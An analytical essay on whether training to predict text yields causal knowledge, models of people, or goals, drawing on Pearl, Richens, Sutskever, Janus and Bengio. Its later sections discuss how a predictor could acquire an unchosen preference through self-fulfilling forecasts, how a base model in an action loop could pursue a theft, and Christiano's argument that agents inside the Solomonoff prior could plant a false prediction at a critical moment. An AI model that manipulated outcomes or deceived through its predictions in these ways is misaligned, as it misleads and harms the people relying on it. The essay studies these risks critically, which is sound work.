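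In the hospital's records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. A good predictor would reproduce both figures. But if an official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. At the third level, about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. No experiment can measure this last figure directly, because the same patient can't be observed both with and without treatment.

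Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that such gaps almost always exist. The theorem covers causal models without loops that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and it allows for hidden common causes. For every such model, there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects of intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise finds that the second level never collapses into the first without assumptions. The third level can collapse into the second, for example when Y always copies X, but the probability of this is zero for a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution.

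Even a complete lack of correlation between two things doesn't rule out that one causes the other. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may be able to cure the quarter of patients who didn't take it and stayed ill. In that case, giving it to everyone would have raised the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

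This objection applies fully to ideal predictors, unlike the one about computing time. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more data nor more computation can answer a question at a higher level if all the available information is at a lower one. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the difference in bits. In some families of systems, a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, but the number of bits needed to answer the interventional ones grows with the square of the system's size. These are worst cases, and the paper concludes only that training on observations need not produce competence with interventions.

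Observations can support conclusions about interventions when combined with assumptions about the mechanism, so the theorem is not a general impossibility result, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. For instance, if we knew that X always comes before Y, we could rule out the mechanism in which Y causes X, though not the one with the hidden coin. A defender of prediction can therefore reply that real data contain more than observations, or that good general assumptions can be combined with the observations.

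### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a machine learning system that only optimises some property of its data, whatever the property, remains at the first level. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, answer that passive data are not always observational. Someone who only reads a scientific paper, for example, still gets experimental results.

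This reply is right, because causal knowledge can lower log loss when the data include interventions. In the coin example, suppose the log also contains 20 trials, marked as such, in which an engineer set X. If X causes Y, a predictor that assumes so needs an average of 0.47 bits for each result, while predictors that assume either of the other mechanisms need a full bit. After 20 trials, their total log loss is typically about 10.6 bits higher, which corresponds to odds of about 1,600 to 1. The marks are needed because, if X causes Y and the engineer sets X by tossing a fair coin, the trials otherwise look just like the other pairs.

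Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a neural network could also learn how to experiment. In their main task, the causal links among five variables, A to E, change from episode to episode. An expert sets each variable in turn, observes the effects, and then chooses the intervention that will raise a specified variable the most. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the expert's actions. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through other variables.

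The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was a major influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Its actions matched the best policy significantly more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. It had to intervene during the test because watching was not enough. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment on only the five marked as relevant, including in combinations it had never seen.

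A second set of tasks involved objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these features earns a reward, and the player has to find out which by changing objects and picking them up. Chinchilla 70B, trained only to predict text, received a written version with four worked examples. The rewarded feature in these examples was always one of the same two. The model could then solve new episodes in which the third feature was rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well for the first two features.

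These systems were small and had no causal loops, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a laboratory or a hospital. But the results are good evidence against the view that passive training can teach only the causal facts stated in the training data. The expert in the five-variable task also relied on experiments that the network could see, which is presumably why imitation did not lead to the self-delusion described earlier, in which a predictor treats its own guesses as evidence.

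This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data included interventions. The network learned a strategy for finding out what causes what, but it would still have to set one of the two coins to determine how they are causally related.

### Can a shorter description reveal the direction?

If nobody has experimented, a defender can look for clues in the structure of the data. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose a way to do this with Kolmogorov complexity. Their condition is that once we know an object's direct causes, nothing else that it does not affect can help to shorten its description. For probability distributions they add a further postulate. If X causes Y and there is no hidden common cause, then, up to a constant,

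K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)).

The shortest description of the whole should describe the cause first and then, separately, the mechanism. This assumes that the two arise independently in nature, so that knowing one does not help to describe the other.

One of the paper's examples amounts to a switch and a meter. The switch X is at +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the meter reading Y is μ + λX plus bell-shaped noise of width σ. Describing the switch takes almost no information. Describing how the meter responds takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ, or 60 bits at 20 bits per number.

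In the other direction, one first has to describe the meter readings alone. They have two humps, and their positions and widths again require μ, λ and σ. The probability that the switch is at +1, given a reading y, is then

½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)),

which requires μ again and the ratio λ/σ². At 20 bits each, this brings the total to 100 bits. The repetition is suspicious, because if a separate mechanism set the switch in response to the meter, its settings would have to match the humps exactly by coincidence. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject this direction.

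But the 40 extra bits appear only because their postulate requires separate descriptions. A program that generates the meter reading first could store the three numbers once and use them twice, which would make it almost as short as the program that starts with the switch. Solomonoff induction would therefore favor the true direction only slightly. The evidence about causes comes from combining short descriptions with the assumption of independent mechanisms.

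Even this assumption doesn't help with the symmetric coins, because the description is equally short in both directions: a fair coin and an agreement rate of 0.9. If X equaled 1 in 70% of cases and Y still copied it 90% of the time, the true direction would need only two numbers, 0.7 and 0.9. The reverse would need three: Y equals 1 in 66% of cases, and X equals 1 in 95% of cases when Y is 1 and in 21% when Y is 0. This difference is evidence of the true direction, but it is weak because one extra number adds only a few bits.

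The assumption of independent mechanisms is often reasonable in physics, but it fails when somebody has adapted one mechanism to another. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that making this assumption is equivalent to assuming that no agents were involved in producing the data. Doctors, for example, decide when to prescribe a drug based on what it does. Much of the data that language models learn from comes from people making such decisions.

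### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt's main theorem starts from what an agent can do, not from data. The agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables in its environment, and receives a utility. Richens and Everitt assume that the variables include all common causes, that the decision doesn't change any variable that affects the utility, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

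The environment may then shift. Someone may fix some of its variables, change their values by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, or choose at random among several such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent acts optimally after every such shift, then in almost all environments of this kind its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its utility. If its expected utility is slightly below the best possible, its decisions still determine an approximate model. The errors in that model are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The proof excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

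The proof uses shifts at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent has to guess Y in the coin machine without seeing either coin. Someone sets X to 1 with probability p and otherwise sets Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9p, so an optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 once p exceeds about 0.56. If Y causes X, or a hidden coin causes both, then Y is 1 with probability 0.5p, and the agent never has a reason to switch. The switch therefore distinguishes the first mechanism from the other two, and dividing 0.5 by the value of p at which it occurs gives 0.9, the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1.

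The conclusion is surprisingly strong, because decisions in a single task reveal causal relations among variables that the agent may never observe. But the premise is also very strong, since an agent that acts well after every intervention already has, in effect, the answers to many questions at Pearl's second level. In a later paper, Richens and other colleagues call this kind of competence "tantamount" to having a causal world model.

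The theorem also doesn't explain how an agent could become so adaptable. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, or learn to generalise in this way. An agent trained only on pairs of coins would have no basis for deciding whether to switch its guess. The theorem therefore implies that gaps in a purely passive predictor's causal knowledge will lead to failures when it acts.

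### What an agent with many goals must know

The later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), considers new goals in an unchanged environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses actions by a deterministic rule. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The paper also assumes that, for every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

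Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.045 at depth 101.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. Before pulling the lever 100 times, a robot presses a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. If it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 90, we can infer from its choices alone that the door opens about 90% of the time.

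An agent whose goals concern only its next step doesn't need to know what causes what. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about its environment's transition probabilities.

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model, they mean that the information is in its policy, though the agent may never use it to plan. This world model is not a full causal model. If X and Y are both part of the current state, an agent can achieve every goal optimally even if we can't tell from its policy whether X causes Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

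Later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and shows that goals offering two alternative sequences are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance instead of competence at every goal. Suppose one bet wins 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent whose success rate is only 5% below the best possible can choose the worse bet at most about 6% of the time, so its choices still show which outcome is more likely.

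Nayebi also proves that this information doesn't in general extend to Pearl's third level. If the recovery rate is 50% both with and without a drug, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half. An agent can know both recovery rates exactly and still not know which is true. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

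Engineers have begun to cite the 2025 theorem as a reason to build better predictors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate agents' environments, cites it to show that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. That is a fair summary if one keeps the theorem's conditions in mind, and it supports the claim that prediction is necessary for at least one important kind of intelligence.

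But both of Richens's theorems show only that a system that acts competently must have certain knowledge. Neither shows that a system trained to predict passively will acquire that knowledge, or that it will act competently once it has it. Richens and Everitt do prove a partial converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to work out good decisions. A defender of the compression thesis would still need a theorem showing that a good passive predictor must have a causal model, and the example of the two coins shows that no such theorem can hold without assumptions about the data or the mechanism behind them.

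## Must a good predictor model agents, and does that give it goals?

People wrote most text, and they wrote it because of what they believed and wanted. Many defenders of prediction conclude that no system can predict text well enough without modelling the people who wrote it.

Ilya Sutskever made this argument several times while he was chief scientist of OpenAI. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described text as a projection of the world, from which a network learns about people's "hopes, dreams and motivations". In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction the way to "operationalize understanding". In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He held that by predicting text, a network could deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas that make people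 act as they do.

The reasoning is that what people write depends on what they believe and want, so a predictor that knew these things could encode their words in fewer bits. Training rewards whatever saves bits, so a system that predicts well enough must have inferred the beliefs and aims behind the text.

Suppose a host in a story offers a guest coffee, and she answers that it would keep her awake. The host will probably pour a cup if she has to work all night, but probably won't if she is about to go to bed. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023) similarly points out that such a reply makes sense only to a listener who knows whether the speaker is likely to want to stay awake.

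### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a system that models writers to predict their text may have to be cleverer than they are. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author picks 101 and 103, multiplies them and types "10403, 101, 103". A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 10,403 to predict what comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the author can still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

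Ordinary text contains similar cases. Scientists report a result after running the experiment, while the predictor has to guess it beforehand. A writer may spend days on a passage that a network has to predict in a fixed number of steps per word. Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up four nonsense words, the last of which is "mongo". A mind that could give "mongo" a probability of 20% could encode it in only 2.3 bits, but it would have to know the speaker extremely well, whereas the speaker hardly had to think. A predictor that knows which mistakes someone will make need not be prone to them itself, any more than an actress playing that person is.

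Yudkowsky concludes that the task is harder than being a human. Critics replied in the comments that this compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. Nobody is perfect at being a human either, and nobody could predict every signal that reaches their own eyes. Even if the critics are right, a more modest conclusion holds, that training continues to reward improvement after a system reaches human ability. This is a good answer to the common view that the cleverest authors set a ceiling, and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses it that way. But a system may not acquire an ability just because training rewards it. The list of primes rewards fast factoring and a pseudorandom file rewards finding the seed, but training could fail to produce either ability.

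### How many bits is a motive worth?

Sutskever's argument relies heavily on the words "well enough". He illustrates it with the last page of a detective novel, where the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name, a reader may have to work out who had a motive and who was lying. Modeling the novelist also helps, because the novelist wants to surprise the reader and so may have made the most obvious suspect innocent.

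If a mystery novel has eight suspects and a predictor gives each the same probability of being guilty, encoding the culprit's name takes 3 bits. If the predictor solves the mystery and gives the right name a probability of 95%, encoding it takes about 0.07 bits. Solving the mystery therefore saves about 2.93 bits. If the novel has 500,000 characters and takes about one bit per character to encode, the saving is about 0.0006% of the novel's encoded length.

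Rarer inferences save even less. Suppose an inference affects one symbol in a million and raises its probability from 0.5 to 1. The saving is

log2(1/0.5) − log2(1/1) = 1 bit

in the whole million. At one bit per symbol, the log loss falls from 1 to 0.999999. A predictor could save as much by making every correct symbol 0.00007% more probable. Two systems can therefore have practically the same log loss when only one of them can make the inference, and nobody knows whether the loss at which an ideal predictor would need it is within reach of any real training run.

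As with the taxi network's rare mistakes, an ideal compressor would still benefit from making the inference, given enough text. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and may use them on more common patterns.

The best reply is that modelling people is useful on almost every page. Suppose tracking what people know and want saves 0.01 bits per symbol in the tenth of all text that describes their dealings with one another. That comes to 1,000 bits per million symbols of all text, a thousand times what the rare inference saves. A network might learn the skill from these common cases and then apply it to the murder. This seems plausible but needs testing, because the orbit experiments showed that a network can predict familiar cases very well without learning the structure that would carry over to others.

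### Someone wiser than any author

Patel asked Sutskever whether predicting human text could lead to better than human performance. Sutskever suggested asking a sufficiently capable network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought a network could extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

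If no such person wrote any of the training text, the training never tests this extrapolation, and a very accurate predictor might not attempt it. Suppose that among 1,000 texts introduced as the words of a great sage, one is genuine and ordinary people made up the rest. Given only the introduction, the best prediction is that an ordinary person wrote what follows. An opening paragraph that the sage was 5,000 times as likely to write as an ordinary person would change the odds to about 5 to 1 in the sage's favour, but someone would first have to write that paragraph.

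The chess networks trained on weak players' games support a limited version of Sutskever's claim. Some played better than the people they had learned from, but mainly because their programs avoided errors that only a minority of those people would have made.

Sutskever's later remarks were more cautious about what larger models would achieve. In a second interview with Patel in November 2025, he suggested that poor generalisation might help explain why models did better on tests than in real use. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that scaling models up 100 times would make a difference but not transform their abilities.

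### Modelling a goal and having one

Even if a predictor has to model people's goals, it doesn't have to share them. A chess network can predict how a beginner will try to win without trying to win itself. As Sutton argued, predicting text does not in itself give a system a goal in the world.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the distinction with a small artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both, even where they conflict. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. A predictor that ignored the author's type would need more bits than one that knew it. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, the difference is one bit per statement in articles by authors who believe only one set.

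Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. A linear probe of the network's internal activity after five tokens could identify the author's type 98% of the time. If each token is a statement and the sets are as described above, this is close to the best possible accuracy, because one in 16 of the authors who believe everything will have drawn all five statements from the same set by chance. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of its output was consistent with that type.

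The network as a whole had no coherent view of the encyclopedia's subject, because it could imitate each of the authors equally well. Andreas claims that language models can similarly infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write.

The evidence from natural text is older and covers only narrow cases. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its neurons indicated whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network generate favourable or unfavourable reviews. In 2021, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to make it empty, and its output never included pouring the beaker out. Another experiment tested models on questions that people often answer wrongly online. A prompt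 attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" helped raise the share of truthful answers from 38% to 58%, while introducing the questions with conspiracy theories reduced it to below 20%.

Andreas stresses that these results don't demonstrate a general ability to represent beliefs and aims. More recent evidence is mostly about behaviour. In a 2026 comparison by Binz and colleagues, base models usually predicted people's choices in psychology experiments better than tuned versions of the same models. Pretraining therefore captures something about how people decide, but predicting a choice accurately is only indirect evidence that a model represents the reasons for it.

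Andreas also offers a rough test for telling beliefs from desires. A part of a system's internal state is like a belief if it carries information about what the system has observed, and like a desire if it affects what the system does but doesn't depend on those observations. By this test, the reviewing network's record of a stranger's attitude is a belief, because it depends on the words the network has read. When the researchers fixed the neuron at its maximum, it no longer depended on those words but still determined what the network wrote, so they had in effect given the network a desire to write positive reviews. Post-training can have a similar effect by making a model write as one kind of character in almost any context.

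### Characters and their simulator

In 2022 a writer known as Janus published *Simulators*, an influential essay on what kind of thing a text predictor is. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*, earlier writers on AI safety had discussed agents, which pursue a goal without further instruction; genies, which carry out orders; and oracles, which answer questions. Janus argued that language models such as GPT were instead simulators, which could produce characters of all three kinds.

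On this view, a language model is more like a law of physics than a person. The same physical laws apply equally to a burglar and the police officer chasing him. Similarly, a language model can write both characters in one scene, and it may predict that the burglar will get caught even though it has just written his escape plan.

That comparison explains well why a base model's apparent aims change with the prompt, but it doesn't show that a predictor can have no aims of its own. Yudkowsky denies that these models are simulators, because working out exactly whom to portray may take more thought than portraying them. Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the training task doesn't determine what a system is. According to one theory of the brain, people also learn by predicting what their senses will tell them, and people have goals. Brains also have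 bodies to keep alive and respond to rewards, so the analogy with brains doesn't show that prediction produces goals, only that being trained to predict doesn't rule them out.

The distinction between a simulator and its characters also matters less when a program carries out what a character decides. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that training a network to predict a chess player's next move rewards it for thinking ahead, and that a model trained to predict power-seeking agents may still seek power. If someone asks a base model what a skilled thief would do next, carries out the answer and reports the result back to the model, the system as a whole pursues the theft, and the harm to the victim is the same even though the goal came from the prompt.

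### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this separation between modelling and having a goal to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing anything. The paper defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Under this definition, a classifier trained with ordinary log loss is not goal-directed, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does have a preference.

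Their design has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what and weighs them by Bayes's rule, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system would treat a text only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would ask what caused them to write it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a product is safe. Its maker will certainly call it safe if it is, and will do so 90% of the time if it isn't. A text predictor would give the maker's claim a probability of 97%. The Scientist AI would use the claim to work out the probability that the product is safe,

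0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.72,

so the claim is worth almost nothing. Here, modelling the writer's aims keeps the system from simply repeating what the writer says.

Bengio and colleagues think such a system could help scientists and check AI agents' actions, blocking any that are too likely to cause harm. They argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to the one correct answer to each question, but would make an agent trained on rewards better at exploiting flaws in its goal.

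One risk is that a forecast can make itself true. Suppose a bank's customers all follow one forecaster. If the forecaster gives a run on the bank a probability of 90%, enough customers withdraw their money that a run happens 90% of the time. If the forecaster gives a probability of 5%, a run happens 5% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average log loss is 0.47 bits for the 90% forecast and 0.29 bits for the 5% forecast. A system trained to minimise log loss on the real outcomes would therefore favour calm. If the higher forecast were 99% instead, and a run then happened 99% of the time, its average log loss would be only 0.08 bits, and the same system would favour a run. Training it to predict would have given it a preference about the world that nobody chose.

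One proposed remedy is to train the system on fixed data, give it no memory from one question to the next, and ask what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This should remove its incentive to influence the outcome, but users may need to know what will happen once they have read the forecast. The method can also fail if the imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned. If the system gives that situation zero probability, conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero, so the training objective does not constrain the answer.

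Users could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to refuse dangerous questions, and they accept that technical measures alone won't be enough. Their research plan also seems to go somewhat beyond pure prediction, because a separate network would propose experiments, favouring those expected to be most informative. People would decide whether to run them, but the network would still need some protection against finding information in harmful ways.

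### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction, might give a lot of weight to agents that want to manipulate its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail.

Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture simulate whole universes, and a program can be short even if intelligent life eventually evolves in the universe it simulates. The inhabitants might realise that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and they could write messages in some easily described place in their universe. A program that simulates the universe and reads out that place is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and it would gain weight if the messages matched the data those people had seen so far. The inhabitants could then write something false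 at a critical moment. *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* describes how they might choose their targets by considering which civilisations use the method, how much weight each target's version of the prior gives to the inhabitants' own universe, and how valuable corrupting the target's predictions would be.

An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it to find the data. Suppose these take 300 and 100 bits. Specifying the manipulators' universe might take 320 bits, and specifying the place where they write might take 30. Dividing their effort among many targets might add the equivalent of another 40. Their program would then have an effective length of 390 bits, compared with 400 for the honest one, and so 1,024 times the weight. The argument depends on the real figures, which nobody knows.

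This would not violate the guarantee that Solomonoff induction predicts well in the long run. If we consider only these two programs, the truth would have a probability of about 1/1,025 at the moment of deception. Encoding the truth would take about 10 bits, and the manipulators would then lose all their weight. Ten bits hardly matter in a long record, but acting on that one false forecast might be disastrous.

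Bengio and colleagues answer that a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra instructions. Ten extra bits would reduce its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. This answer works if somebody has to add the agenda to an otherwise honest theory, but it doesn't directly address Christiano's argument, because his agents evolve from short laws that don't specify any goals. Their other answer seems stronger. If a system with limited computing power used some of it to plot, it would have less left for prediction, and its predictions would get worse. They say the threat needs more research.

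Critics have also questioned whether the manipulators would act as the argument requires. They could not observe whether anyone was reading their messages, might have to simulate an enormous number of universes to choose their targets, and would be competing with rival civilisations for the same influence. Wyeth used to oppose the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he gives it some credence, with many reservations. Solomonoff induction does not assume that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts, and he thinks this mistake could allow manipulation. A commenter on the essay replies that nobody has worked out the argument formally, and that it may not apply to any approximation of Solomonoff induction that we could run.

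David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. If he is right, we can't dismiss the worry just because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction to help explain modern deep learning (Sterkenburg 2026), but the analogy is weak here. A language model has far too little computing power to simulate a universe until life evolves. It is just as far from being able to run the honest program in the example, so a real predictor has to rely on theories that need less computation, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to think that those theories would contain agents trying to deceive it.
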